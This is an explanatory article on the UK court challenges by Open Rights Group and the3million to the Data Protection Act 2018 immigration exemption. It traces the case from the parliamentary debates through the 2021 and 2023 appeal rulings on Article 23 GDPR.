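# The Open Rights Group and the3million challenge to the immigration exemption in the UK Data Protection Act 2018

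## The immigration exemption and the rights it removed

The immigration exemption, in paragraph 4 of Schedule 2 to the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, lets an organisation refuse people some of their rights over their personal data where honouring those rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control. Two campaign groups challenged it in court: Open Rights Group, a British organisation that works on privacy and free speech online, and the3million, which represents EU citizens living in the UK. They used judicial review, in which a court decides whether the state has acted lawfully. The groups lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on appeal in 2021. In 2023 they won again, in the High Court and on appeal, against a redrafted version.

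### The rights at stake

The rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that applied from 25 May 2018. They belong to the "data subject", the person the data is about, and bind the "controller", the body that decides how and why to use the data. A controller must tell people what it is doing with their data, whether it collected the data from them (Article 13) or from somebody else (Article 14). People can ask to see their data (Article 15) and, in certain circumstances, can have it erased (Article 17) or have its use restricted (Article 18). They can also object to some kinds of processing on grounds particular to their situation (Article 21), and the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

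A subject access request under Article 15 entitles a person to a copy of their personal data. The controller must also disclose why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it expects to keep it, and its source if it came from elsewhere. Article 15(1)(h) also requires the controller to disclose automated decision-making, including profiling. For automated decisions that the GDPR regulates, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

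Lawyers call access the "gateway" right because it opens the way to the others, as Singh (2023) explained in the Court of Appeal in *The 3Million*. Someone who has never seen their file cannot know what to ask the controller to correct or erase. In written evidence to Parliament in March 2018, Open Rights Group and the3million described the case of a man whom the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, detained for 17 months because it denied that he was British. His lawyers made a subject access request and found that the Home Office itself held evidence of his citizenship.

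### Paragraph 4 in its 2018 version

Paragraph 4 applied to personal data that a controller processed for "the maintenance of effective immigration control" or for investigating or detecting activities that would undermine it. The Act did not define "effective immigration control".

Even for these purposes, the rights fell away only "to the extent that" applying them "would be likely to prejudice" immigration control or the investigation. This prejudice test required the controller to consider each request individually and to withhold only the part of the file whose release would cause the prejudice. "Likely" required a lower probability than it does in ordinary speech. The High Court's judgment in the first case, *R (Open Rights Group and anr) v SSHD and anr* (Supperstone, 2019), took its meaning from a 2003 ruling on the previous Act, which required "a very significant and weighty chance"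 of prejudice. That chance could still fall far short of more probable than not.

Where a controller met the test, it could withhold the information due under Articles 13 and 14 and refuse requests for access, erasure, restriction or an end to processing. It was also exempt from the GDPR's general principles, such as fairness and transparency, so far as they matched those rights. The exemption did not remove the right to have errors corrected (Article 16), the duty to pass corrections on to recipients (Article 19), the right to move data between services (Article 20), the rules on how a controller must answer requests (Article 12) or the protections against purely automated decisions (Article 22).

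A further rule applied when one organisation passed personal data to another. Suppose a local council ("Controller 1" in the Act) gave a tenant's address to the Home Office ("Controller 2") for immigration enforcement. If the Home Office could lawfully withhold information from the tenant, the council could too, to the same extent. Without the rule, the tenant could have learned from the council what the Home Office was entitled to conceal. The rule covered only the duties to inform and to give access, so it gave the council no ground for refusing to erase data.

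The text also let any controller that processed data for the stated purposes use the exemption, not only public authorities. The Home Office's examples included an airline operating a removal flight and a company delivering frontline services for the department. Supperstone accepted that the exemption also covered private landlords.

The Data Protection Act 1998 had no immigration exemption. When the Home Office needed to withhold immigration data under that Act, it relied on the exemption for preventing and detecting crime.

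### Article 23 and the rank of EU law

Article 23(1) of the GDPR allows national law to restrict these rights on certain conditions. A restriction must be made by a "legislative measure", respect "the essence of the fundamental rights and freedoms" and be "a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society" to safeguard one of the listed aims. These include national security, the prevention of crime and the protection of court proceedings. Immigration control is not listed by name, and the government relied on a broader entry for "other important objectives of general public interest".

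Article 23(2) then says that the measure "shall contain specific provisions", at least where relevant, on eight matters:

- (a) the purposes or categories of processing;
- (b) the categories of personal data;
- (c) how far the restriction reaches;
- (d) safeguards against abuse and against unlawful access or transfer;
- (e) which controllers, or kinds of controller, may use it;
- (f) storage periods and the safeguards that go with them;
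- (g) the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- (h) people's right to learn of the restriction, unless telling them could defeat its purpose.

Paragraph 4 had no provisions of its own on safeguards, storage periods, risks or notice to the person affected, and the outcome of the first case came to depend on whether the paragraph needed them.

British courts cannot ordinarily set aside an Act of Parliament. While the UK was an EU member state, however, they had to disapply any statute that conflicted with EU legislation if they could not resolve the conflict through interpretation. Brexit did not immediately change this. Warby (2021) explained for the Court of Appeal in *The Open Rights Group v SSHD* that the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 kept the GDPR in domestic law, where it became the UK GDPR when the transition period ended on 31 December 2020. The same Act preserved the priority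 of such retained law over statutes passed before the UK left. The Data Protection Act was one of those statutes, so the exemption had to comply with the UK GDPR or be disapplied. Both sides agreed on this, and Singh described the result as Parliament's own will. Parliament has since ended the general priority of retained EU law.

### The case for an exemption

Baroness Williams of Trafford, a Home Office minister, defended paragraph 4 in the House of Lords on 13 November 2017. According to Hansard's *Committee* (2017), she argued that the GDPR had widened people's rights and that immigration control needed a matching protection. One of her examples was a person the Home Office suspected of overstaying a visa. If an access request revealed what officials were doing to trace the person, he or she could move on before the officials arrived.

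Her other example was an applicant for an extension of stay whom officials suspected of giving false information. The officials might check the story with third parties, and an applicant who learned of the check might abscond. Williams added that such procedures could become common knowledge. Later applicants might then tailor their evidence to what they knew the Home Office would look at.

Alison Samedi, the civil servant in charge of data protection policy for the immigration system, described a wider set of situations to the High Court. The Home Office searches travel data for patterns that suggest abuse, and marriage-based applications for signs of a sham. It worried that people could stop this profiling by objecting to it. A person might also use the right to erasure to delete an immigration history that officials needed to decide the next application. These examples go beyond tipping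 off and explain why the exemption covered more than access requests.

Immigration control covers entry, conditions of stay and removal, and it involves many bodies besides the Home Office. According to the claimants, officials chose "effective immigration control" as a "wrap-around" term so that Parliament would not have to keep amending the provision. The government considered the breadth harmless because the prejudice test would limit each use.

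Many breaches of immigration law are crimes, but the Home Office often prefers to remove people administratively rather than prosecute them. When authorities process data to investigate or prosecute crime, a separate law enforcement regime applies instead of the GDPR. Samedi's remaining point was that the exemption let the government maintain control "without unnecessarily criminalising those who commit immigration offences", and that it left them with the protections of the GDPR.

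Williams also stressed the exemption's limits, saying that officials would have to decide each request on its merits and that people could still complain to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. At the bill's next stage in the Lords, on 13 December, Williams called the restriction a "pause button" that the controller would have to release once the risk of prejudice had passed, as Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017) records.

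### The case against it

The Liberal Democrat peers Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Hamwee led the opposition in the Lords. Clement-Jones reminded the House that clause 28 of the Data Protection Bill of 1983 would also have limited data rights on grounds that included immigration control. Sir Norman Lindop, who chaired the Data Protection Committee, called that clause "a palpable fraud upon the public", and opponents in the Lords had it removed. Clement-Jones asked the Home Office for real cases where answering an access request had harmed the public interest. Williams answered with her two illustrations.

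Hamwee replied that both of those described criminal offences. Open Rights Group's *Immigration Exemptions*, a briefing on the minister's speech, also objects that overstaying and giving false information are crimes, and that the bill already contained an exemption for preventing and detecting crime. Williams answered that criminal investigation is not always the proportionate response to someone who is in the country unlawfully. That is a fair reason not to prosecute, but it does less to explain why the Home Office could no longer manage with the crime exemption, which it had used for years without serious mishap, as far as Parliament heard. Singh later noted that most of the rights have their own limits, so the government could often cite a public interest, such as the risk that a person might abscond, without an immigration exemption. The profiling examples support the government's case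 better, since a suspicious travel pattern may justify closer questioning at the border without being evidence of a crime.

Hamwee also objected that the controller applying the test would in most cases be the Home Office, which would decide whether a safeguard against it interfered with its own work. The person affected might not know that it held any data about them. Hamwee described a young man, born and raised in Lancashire, who applied for a driving licence and received a Home Office letter telling him to leave the country.

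Ministers made one concession, changing the exemption so that it no longer covered the rights to correction and portability, which they had concluded posed little risk to immigration control. Hamwee asked what use a right to correct errors would be to a person who could not see them, and quoted the Information Commissioner's Office, which had warned that "the system lacks transparency and is fundamentally unfair". The concession satisfied Labour's spokesman, Lord Kennedy, who had signed the earlier amendment to delete the paragraph, but Hamwee forced a vote on deletion and lost by 92 to 222.

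On 5 March 2018, the day the House of Commons was due to debate the bill, the two groups' solicitors wrote to the Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, asking her to remove the clause and saying the groups would seek judicial review if it became law. Leigh Day's *Legal action started over government plans to block immigration data access* (2018) sets out their reasons. Jim Killock of Open Rights Group called the clause "an attempt to disguise the Home Office's mistakes". Nicolas Hatton of the3million pointed to the government's planned post-Brexit register for EU citizens, who would need to see their records to contest a refusal.

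That argument depended on how often the Home Office got things wrong. The groups' evidence, as Warby summarised it, began with a 2016 review for the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration of the checks that banks had to make before opening accounts. When a search of the Home Office database marked somebody as disqualified from having an account, it was wrong in 10% of cases. In the second quarter of 2017, 47% of appeals against Home Office immigration decisions succeeded. The groups could also point to the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office had treated long-settled people from Commonwealth countries as illegal immigrants because they lacked papers to prove their status.

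The 10% figure applies to positive matches in bank checks, although the groups' submission to Parliament presented it as the error rate for immigration status checks in general. The 47% figure does not measure faulty records, because an appeal can succeed on new evidence or a different reading of the law. The anonymised cases in the groups' submission are more direct evidence of errors. In one, the Home Office refused a man citizenship, saying he had admitted, in reply to its letter, to working unlawfully. His file showed that it had never sent him a letter, and his lawyers had the refusal overturned. These few cases were chosen by campaigners and cannot show how common such errors were, but they do show that access requests brought some to light.

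### The first year of use

The Act passed in May 2018 with the exemption in it, and the litigation then forced the Home Office to disclose how it was using the exemption. In the Act's first year, the Home Office received 27,984 subject access requests about the border and immigration system. Caseworkers took 18,332 of them forward for response and relied on the exemption in 10,823 of the responses (59%).

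Samedi told the court that most of these refusals withheld little information. The Home Office had checked a sample of 100 decisions and found that staff were not blacking out personal information "in a blanket way". In most cases they had removed small amounts, mainly about the Warnings Index, a database that officials can search for people, documents and organisations of interest to the Home Office and other public authorities. Samedi said that even confirming that somebody was not on the index could help people get around border controls. If staff removed the answer whether or not the person was listed, that would help explain why the exemption was used in most responses but removed little from each.

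The sample was small, though, and the Home Office was assessing its own work. The length of a redaction is also a poor guide to its importance, since one line may contain the mistake that led to a refusal. More basically, redactions were hard to challenge because the Home Office did not state in its standard reply that it had used an exemption. Samedi acknowledged this during the case and undertook to change the reply.

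## The first case, from defeat in 2019 to victory in 2021

Open Rights Group and the3million filed their claim on 24 August 2018, three months after the exemption took effect. They sued the Home Secretary and the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and asked the High Court to declare the exemption unlawful and disapply it. Their main ground was that the exemption breached Article 23 of the GDPR and the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They also alleged discrimination, but at the hearing in July 2019 their barrister, Ben Jaffey, accepted that this added nothing to the main ground.

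The groups challenged the legislation itself rather than bringing the case of someone whose request the Home Office had wrongly refused. Sir James Eadie, for the government, pointed out that they also did not allege systematic misuse. The case therefore depended on what Parliament had to write into an exemption, and the Home Office's record was mainly background.

Liberty, a human rights organisation, supported the groups, arguing that the exemption gave controllers so much discretion that nobody could foresee how they would use it. The Information Commissioner also took part, represented by Christopher Knight. He agreed with the government that the exemption was clear enough to count as law, and accepted that the evidence showed a need for it, but argued that it was disproportionate without statutory guidance on how to apply it. People who asked for immigration data were often vulnerable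 and unlikely to have the money to sue, and the data would often reveal their racial or ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

### Why the High Court upheld the exemption

Mr Justice Supperstone dismissed the claim on 3 October 2019. He reasoned that paragraph 4 was permissive because it gave controllers a ground for refusal, which they had to justify in each case, without ordering them to withhold anything. He concluded that the exemption "itself involves no interference with any individual's rights". In his view, the EU rulings requiring strict necessity concerned laws that interfered with rights or made others do so. For a permissive law, he considered it enough that Parliament could reasonably think an exemption necessary.

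He took his method from *The Christian Institute and others v The Lord Advocate* (2016), a UK Supreme Court case about a plan to give every child in Scotland a "named person", a professional who would look out for the child's welfare and exchange information with health boards, councils and other services. The court found that the information-sharing rules were not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Officials had to read the Scottish Act together with the Data Protection Act 1998 and an EU directive to work out which rule prevailed. The rules also lacked safeguards. Officials could, for example, disclose a girl's pregnancy without telling her or her parents.

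The same judges declined to find the Scottish Act itself disproportionate. They said that a challenge on that ground faces a "high hurdle" if the legislation has not yet been put into practice, because it fails unless the law would cause unjustified interference in all or almost all cases. Supperstone applied both parts of the ruling. He found the immigration exemption easy to understand, unlike the Scottish rules, and saw no evidence that it would cause unjustified interference in all or almost all cases.

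He also found safeguards outside paragraph 4. The Act had to be read with the GDPR, which requires proportionality. Courts allowed a controller to use an exemption only where necessary, and Supperstone quoted a 2016 ruling in which Mr Justice Warby, who would later overturn Supperstone's decision, called this test "a strict one". People could complain to the Commissioner or go to court. Because the exemption did not affect Article 12, a controller who refused a request normally had to give reasons.

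This design is coherent because Parliament cannot foresee every disclosure that might do harm, so it sets a general test and leaves the regulator and the courts to check each use. As Eadie observed, many other exemptions in the Act, including the one for crime and taxation, relied on the same safeguards. The practical weakness was that people could complain only if they knew the Home Office had withheld something, and its standard reply did not tell them.

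Supperstone had accepted that safeguards could lie elsewhere in the law, so he covered the list in Article 23(2) in only five short paragraphs. He did not discuss storage periods. He also rejected the Commissioner's argument. He said the Supreme Court had wanted guidance in the Scottish case to reduce the risk of disproportionate disclosures, but had not held that a clear law would be unlawful without guidance.

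The two groups called the exemption "a blunt instrument, poorly defined and ripe for abuse" in a joint statement that appears in EIN's *Open Rights Group and the3million to appeal after High Court dismisses challenge*. Lord Justice Singh gave them permission to appeal on 14 November 2019.

### The arguments on appeal

Lord Justice Singh, Lord Justice Underhill and Lord Justice Warby heard the appeal on 24 and 25 February 2021. The groups argued that EU law did not distinguish between exemptions that interfere with data rights and exemptions that permit others to do so. They said the state had to show that either kind was strictly necessary, and had to set out the limits and safeguards in the legislation or in guidance with the force of law.

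The Commissioner agreed about strict necessity but asked for less. Knight wanted guidance that controllers had to obey or at least take into account, or that a court had to consider. With such guidance, paragraph 4 could have stayed as it was.

The government defended Supperstone's reasoning and called Article 23(2) a checklist of topics that any part of domestic law could cover. Going through the list, Eadie relied on the Commissioner's enforcement powers for safeguards against abuse, and on the GDPR's general principle of limiting storage for storage periods. But those provisions apply to personal data generally. If they were enough, almost any exemption would satisfy Article 23(2), however little its drafters had thought about it.

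### Article 23(2) as a condition of validity

The Court of Appeal unanimously allowed the appeal on 26 May 2021. Warby, who wrote the judgment, began with the wording of Article 23(2), which he read to mean that a measure can validly restrict a right only if it contains a specific provision on each relevant matter listed there. A matter is relevant if it bears on whether the restriction respects the essence of the right and is necessary and proportionate.

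The history of the text supported him. The GDPR's predecessor, the Data Protection Directive of 1995, also allowed exemptions but had no such list. EU lawmakers added one to the GDPR in mandatory terms, and the government's reading left it with "no significant purpose or function".

Warby also explained the purpose of the list, which answered the strongest part of Supperstone's reasoning. He held that a general rule that every refusal must be necessary and proportionate does not protect people well enough unless the legislature has first considered how the particular exemption will affect them and whether it needs specific rules. Such rules make an exemption more transparent, improve decisions and make them easier to review. Warby thought the evidence about Home Office decision-making reinforced the need for them.

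### Derogation and strict necessity

Supperstone had treated the case as one about justifying an interference with a right. When police search a house, for example, the householder still has a right to privacy, and the state must justify the intrusion. Jaffey argued that an exemption under Article 23 is different because it is a derogation, which narrows or removes the right itself. Where the immigration exemption applies, a person has no right of access to the withheld data.

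Warby accepted the distinction. He found some support for it in *South Lanarkshire*, a 2013 Supreme Court case in which Baroness Hale said that "necessary" means "reasonably" necessary "at least in the context of justification rather than derogation". Supperstone had taken this to mean that derogation was not at issue in that case. Warby thought it suggested that derogations might face a stricter test, and later EU rulings confirmed that they did. He classed *Christian Institute* as a justification case, so the groups did not have to meet its high threshold.

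The EU rulings came from the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the large panel that hears its most important cases. Warby considered five: *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), *Tele2/Watson* (2016), *Opinion 1/15* (2017), and *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net* (both 2020). All concerned the retention or transfer of communications or travel data for security purposes.

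In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a Swedish case and a British one together. Sweden's telecoms regulator had ordered the operator Tele2 to retain its customers' communications data. In the British case, Tom Watson and two others challenged a 2014 Act that let the Home Secretary give operators similar orders. Open Rights Group intervened in that case, Jaffey acted for Watson and Eadie for the British government, so several of those involved in the exemption case knew the argument well. The court ruled out general and indiscriminate retention but allowed targeted retention to fight serious crime (press release, *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data*, 2016).

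More important for the immigration case, the court also held that a law giving authorities access to retained data had to do more than require them to pursue a permitted aim. It had to lay down binding, clear and precise rules on when and how they could get access. Paragraph 4 had much the same defect, since it named an aim and a test of prejudice but had no procedure for applying them.

The British Act in *Tele2/Watson* was also permissive. It allowed a minister to order data retention where the minister considered it necessary and proportionate, but did not itself require anyone to retain data. The power to direct telecoms companies in *Privacy International* was permissive too. Since the EU court had applied strict necessity to both, Warby found no basis for a less strict test for permissive laws.

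Eadie replied that those cases involved unusually wide and serious intrusions. Retaining the communications data of whole populations is indeed a far greater intrusion than blacking out a few lines of an immigration file. But *La Quadrature du Net* made his reply hard to sustain. It concerned French and Belgian data retention laws and was the only one of the five rulings to deal with the GDPR. The EU court held that restrictions under Article 23 must go no further than is strictly necessary, and that any measure must meet the specific requirements of Article 23(2). The court applied this rule to Article 23 in general, with no exception for milder intrusions. Supperstone could not have considered the ruling, which came a year after his judgment, but it remained part of UK law because it came before the Brexit transition ended.

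Warby also drew support from draft guidelines that the European Data Protection Board, an EU body that promotes consistent application of the GDPR, had adopted in December 2020. The final version, *Guidelines 10/2020 on restrictions under Article 23 GDPR* (2021), keeps the passage he relied on. As a rule, the restricting measure should cover every item on the list, and the legislator must justify leaving one out. The guidelines also give examples of what specific provisions might contain. A law could require controllers to review each restriction periodically, set a storage period that allows extra time for possible litigation, or name concrete risks, such as mistaken profiling that leads to discrimination.

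### Why the existing guidance was not enough

Warby also said that paragraph 4 contained nothing about any of the eight matters. This is an overstatement, because the paragraph named the purposes of the processing and listed the rights it restricted. But it still omitted half of the eight matters, and Warby found no other legislative measure that covered them.

The Home Office had only draft guidance on its intranet. It had not finalised the draft because it wanted the new law to "bed in" and was waiting for the Commissioner's guidance. Nobody argued that an internal draft could count as a legislative measure.

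The Commissioner had published guidance in February 2020, after the High Court's decision. Warby thought it of some value but "somewhat vague", and no law required controllers to follow or even consider it. Eadie argued that a public authority might still have to take it into account under the ordinary principles of public law. Warby thought that, even if so, this would not be enough for Article 23(2), and he added that private bodies and individuals could use the exemption too.

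The Supreme Court had recently taken a similar approach to Home Office policy in *Hemmati* (2019), which concerned the detention of asylum seekers under an EU regulation. The judges held that the limits on officials' discretion had to be in a binding provision, and that the Home Office's detention policy did not meet that standard.

### What the ruling left open

The missing provisions were enough to decide the appeal, so Warby did not rule on whether the exemption breached the Charter. Although he favoured the groups' argument on strict necessity, he did not apply that test to the exemption. He agreed with Supperstone that immigration control was an important public interest that could justify a restriction under Article 23(1). The judgment therefore left open whether an exemption with proper safeguards would be lawful.

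The court also did not say what the missing provisions should contain. Parliament or ministers might reasonably conclude that some items on the list were irrelevant, or that the GDPR's general limits were sufficient for others. The government was wrong to insist that nobody had to consider these questions. Warby provisionally thought that the safeguards had to be part of the legislation creating the exemption, but he did not decide the point.

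The ruling gave nobody immediate access to their data. The judges had put off deciding what order to make, and the exemption stayed in use. Waleed Sheikh, a solicitor for the two groups, said in Computer Weekly's *UK immigration exemption in Data Protection Act found unlawful* (2021) that the practical effects were hard to predict because the court had not yet chosen a remedy. The ruling concerned everyone whose data might fall under the exemption, not only EU citizens, and it left the Act's other exemptions in place. Some reports made the victory sound much larger than it was. The Guardian's *EU citizens win right to access personal data held by Home Office* (2021) reported that EU citizens had won the right to "full access" to records about them. A law firm's note, Giambrone & Partners' *EU Citizens Win The Right Of Access Home Office Data* (2021), told them that they could now get "maximum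 access".

The groups overstated the result in a different way. The headline of their announcement, Open Rights Group's *Immigration Exemption judged unlawful, excessive, wrong by Court of Appeal*, suggests that the judges found the exemption excessive, but they did not decide that question. Panopticon's *Court of Appeal finds DPA exemption is unlawful under GDPR* (2021), a post on a barristers' blog, predicted that courts would now require other exemptions to meet both parts of Article 23.

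### The power to suspend the ruling

The parties returned to court on 8 October 2021 to argue about the remedy. The exemption would cease to apply once the court declared that it conflicted with the UK GDPR, and the government wanted time to amend the law first. By the end of the hearing both sides and the Commissioner agreed that the court could suspend its declaration, but the judges still had to find a legal basis for doing so.

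Under EU case law, only the EU's own court could temporarily suspend a ruling that national law conflicted with a substantive EU rule, and since Brexit British courts could no longer refer cases there. In *Open Rights Group v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), the Court of Appeal's judgment of 29 October, Warby reasoned that this restriction existed to keep EU law uniform across the member states and had no place in a legal system where the EU court no longer had authority. He also reasoned that the power to suspend a ruling was meant to prevent legal disorder, and that concluding nobody could now use it would defeat that purpose. Underhill added that the power came entirely from retained EU law, and that nobody had argued for an equivalent in the common law.

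The test that Warby adopted is demanding, because a suspension deprives people of rights that the legislature has given them:

- The need for legal certainty must be compelling enough to override those rights for a time.
- The suspension must be temporary and last no longer than is strictly necessary.
- The government must have acted in good faith.
- Disapplying the law at once must cause "serious difficulties".

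Warby did not doubt the government's good faith. The Home Office relied on the exemption so often that reviewing cases without it would be "hugely disruptive", and the groups conceded there would be serious practical problems in the short term. An immediate order would also have left an exemption on the statute book with no effect. Finally, the defect could be repaired. Warby accepted that nothing in the UK GDPR ruled out an exemption for the same purpose, and thought it likely that a scheme with proper safeguards could serve at least some of the old exemption's aims, though he did not approve any particular scheme.

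### The deadline and the private sector

The government first offered only to put draft regulations before Parliament by 31 January 2022, with no date for bringing them into force. When pressed, it suggested a final deadline of 21 April, nearly eleven months after the main ruling. The groups proposed 30 November 2021 and the Commissioner 31 December. By early September the Home Office had done little more than instruct lawyers to draft the regulations. Warby called its approach "far too relaxed" and noted that in an earlier surveillance case the government had been given little more than six months, even though it had to set up a new public body. At the hearing the government agreed to have the new law in force by 31 January, and the groups accepted that date.

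The remaining dispute was whether the suspension should also cover private companies and individuals. Jaffey argued that it should cover only public authorities, because the government had produced no evidence that anyone else needed it. The Commissioner sided with the government, and so did the court. Warby pointed out that employers, landlords and transport operators have legal duties in immigration control, and that many are small businesses without specialist advice. He thought two sets of rules would create more uncertainty, and he doubted that the court could draw a clear line between the public and private sectors. He also thought it constitutionally novel to hand the problem back to Parliament while disapplying the exemption for one part of society.

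Jaffey's argument was stronger on the evidence. Warby admitted that the court had little or no material on how private bodies would be affected, and he inferred the disruption from their legal duties. This is hard to reconcile with his demand for proof of need on the length of the suspension. His worry about two parallel regimes is more persuasive, especially for three months.

The court declared that the exemption did not satisfy Article 23(2) of the UK GDPR, but suspended the declaration until 31 January 2022. It would extend this deadline only if something unexpected happened. Knight (2021) explained in *Immigration Exemption Update* that the exemption would cease to apply if the government missed the deadline. The government's amending regulations came into force on 31 January, the day of the deadline, according to 5RB's *R (Open Rights Group) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*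 (2022).

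## The 2022 redraft and the second case

The Home Office showed the two groups and the Information Commissioner a draft of its new exemption on 28 October 2021, the day before the Court of Appeal set the January deadline. The redraft kept the purposes, the restricted rights and the prejudice test of the 2018 version, and added conditions on how officials could use the exemption. The Home Office made the changes by regulations, which ministers write and Parliament can approve or reject but not amend.

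*The Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2022* (2022) amended paragraph 4 and added paragraphs 4A and 4B. Under the new rules:

- Only the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Office, could use the exemption.
- The Secretary of State first had to have an "immigration exemption policy document" explaining how the department assessed prejudice and how it prevented abuse of the data or unlawful access to it.
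- Officials had to decide case by case how far a right would cause prejudice, and had to "have regard" to the policy document when they did so.
- The Secretary of State had to keep the document under review and publish it in whatever way seemed appropriate.
- Officials had to record each decision to use the exemption, with reasons, and tell the person about it unless doing so might itself cause prejudice.

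The duty to tell people about a refusal filled a gap that the first case had exposed in the Home Office's standard reply, but the exception to that duty was wide. Officials could refuse a right only where honouring it "would be likely to" cause prejudice, yet they could choose not to tell the person about the refusal where doing so merely "may" cause prejudice. Article 23(2)(h) also uses "may".

Private companies and landlords lost the exemption. The regulations also repealed the rule that let councils that passed data to the Home Office withhold whatever the Home Office could. Three months earlier, the government had opposed ending the exemption immediately for private bodies. But the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2022) said that a private landlord was unlikely ever to have met the conditions, and it predicted no significant impact on business.

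### The policy document and the warnings about it

Much of the detail was in the Home Office's *Immigration Exemption Policy Document (DRAFT)* (2021), which told staff to presume that they would release the data, to look for evidence that release would harm immigration control, and to consider other restrictions before using the immigration exemption. Staff also had to ask whether the person's rights outweighed that harm, and to restore a right once the risk had passed. For example, if a suspected offender asked for a file while the Home Office was planning enforcement action, staff could withhold the relevant data until the reason for concern had ended.

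The objection was to the legal status of these instructions, which were sensible and in some cases went further than the regulations. The Commissioner wrote to the Home Office on 9 November 2021 that the draft regulations did not comply with Article 23(2). The Home Office replied on 25 November, and on 7 December the Commissioner wrote again, confirming the view that the safeguards planned for the policy document belonged in the regulations themselves. This correspondence appears in the Court of Appeal's *The3Million v SSHD* (2023). The Home Office put the draft regulations before Parliament three days after the second letter, having made only what it called "minor amendments" in response to the consultation.

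The two groups made the same objection in Open Rights Group's *Parliamentary briefing note on proposed legislative amendments to the Immigration Exemption*, dated 6 January 2022. They also thought the policy document itself was poor. They said it added nothing to the general law or to existing Home Office practice, and it required use of the exemption to be "strictly necessary" on one page but only "necessary" on the next.

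The first judgment gave the government's approach some support, because it had left room to treat some items in Article 23(2) as irrelevant or already covered. The Home Office went through the items and concluded that the exemption already dealt with purposes, categories of data, scope and risks, and that storage periods were irrelevant because the exemption did not extend them. It then amended the exemption on the remaining three items, which were safeguards, controllers and the duty to inform people.

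On 18 January, Kevin Foster, the immigration minister, presented the policy document's flexibility as an advantage to a Commons committee, calling it an "evolving" and a "living" document (Hansard, *Draft Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2022*, 2022). Labour supported the regulations, although its spokeswoman, Naz Shah, criticised the Home Office's record. Mhairi Black opposed them for the Scottish National Party because the guidance had no force in law. Michael Fabricant, a Conservative, asked whether Foster would soon be back with another amendment. Foster replied that he believed the regulations met the judgment but could not promise that nobody would sue.

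Both Houses had approved the regulations by 25 January, according to UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2022*. The Liberal Democrat peers who had fought the original exemption did not get a debate in the Lords chamber until 31 January, the day the regulations took effect. In Hansard's *Data Protection* (2022), Baroness Hamwee said of the policy document, "It is not legislation at all." Lord Clement-Jones warned that the Home Office was in great danger of losing another judicial review, and Lord Paddick thought a new case was inevitable.

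Baroness Williams, still the minister, answered by citing recital 41 of the UK GDPR, which says that a "legislative measure" need not be an act adopted by a parliament. Clement-Jones interrupted to say that it still had to be a legislative measure and not guidance. The recital helped her little because, after Brexit, ministers had replaced the phrase "legislative measure" in Article 23 with a requirement to make regulations, which both Houses must approve.

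### Six complaints in the High Court

The groups applied for judicial review on 25 April 2022. Jaffey again appeared for the groups and Knight for the Commissioner, while Aidan Eardley now represented the government. Mr Justice Saini heard the case on 21 March 2023 and found the 2022 version unlawful eight days later. The groups did not dispute that the UK could have an immigration exemption, but argued that its limits and safeguards had to be set out in law.

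In the first five months of the redrafted exemption, the Home Office relied on it in response to about 66% of subject access requests, compared with 59% in the first year of the 2018 version, according to the High Court's judgment in *The3Million v Home Secretary* (2023). Neither figure measures how much data officials withheld, but 66% is hard to reconcile with the government's evidence that a real need to withhold data was likely to be rare.

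Saini also thought the government had shown little appreciation of how vulnerable the people affected were. Besides lacking money, which the Commissioner had stressed in the first case, they were often unaware of their rights and pressed for time. In its written case, the government had called the data rights in the UK GDPR "second order rights", which Saini said was "simply wrong". He thought this evidence showed why the safeguards had to be clear and precise, though he did not base his decision on it.

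The groups made six complaints about the content of the exemption, and the Commissioner supported two of them.

| Complaint | Commissioner | High Court | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective immigration control" is too vague a purpose (Article 23(2)(a)) | Did not support it | Rejected it | Rejected it |
| No express test balancing prejudice against the person's rights | Did not support it | Accepted it | Left it undecided |
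| No specific provision on scope or controllers ((c) and (e)) | Did not support it | Rejected it | Did not rule, as the groups dropped it |
| No specific safeguards against abuse ((d)) | Supported it | Accepted it | Accepted it |
| No storage periods ((f)) | Did not support it | Rejected it | Rejected it |
| No provision on risks to people's rights ((g)) | Supported it | Accepted it | Accepted it |

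The complaint about scope and controllers was weak, because the 2022 version listed the rights that it restricted and named a single controller.

The balancing test was a harder question. Everyone agreed that officials had to weigh the prejudice to immigration control against the interests of the person asking. The regulations did not say so, and the groups argued that the wording allowed even negligible prejudice to remove a right. Eardley said the duty was implicit. He relied on *Zaw Lin*, a 2015 case in which two men facing the death penalty had sought data from the Metropolitan Police. Mr Justice Green had held that nearly identical words in the crime exemption of the 1998 Act required a proportionality exercise.

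Saini was not persuaded, because nobody in *Zaw Lin* had challenged the exemption itself, whereas the first immigration case and the EU rulings behind it required precision about how and when officials could use a derogation. The policy document did contain an instruction for staff to weigh the two sides, but it was not binding, and Saini thought it would be "relatively straightforward" to put that duty in the regulations.

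David Erdos, an academic lawyer, had already doubted in the *Modern Law Review* that the redraft fully met Article 23. Erdos (2023) wrote in *Leave to Remain?*, a post on a constitutional law blog, that the High Court had confirmed those doubts.

### The appeal and the role of Parliament

The government appealed. Lord Justice Singh, who had sat on the first appeal, heard the case in November 2023 with Lord Justice Lewison and Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing. They unanimously dismissed the appeal on 11 December ([2023] EWCA Civ 1474).

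Singh, who wrote the judgment, relied on three principles. The first, already central to Warby's judgment, was that an exemption needs specific provisions. A sufficiently precise policy might satisfy that requirement, so he added a second principle, that the provisions must be binding rules of law. A policy is therefore not enough, even where public law would normally oblige officials to follow it.

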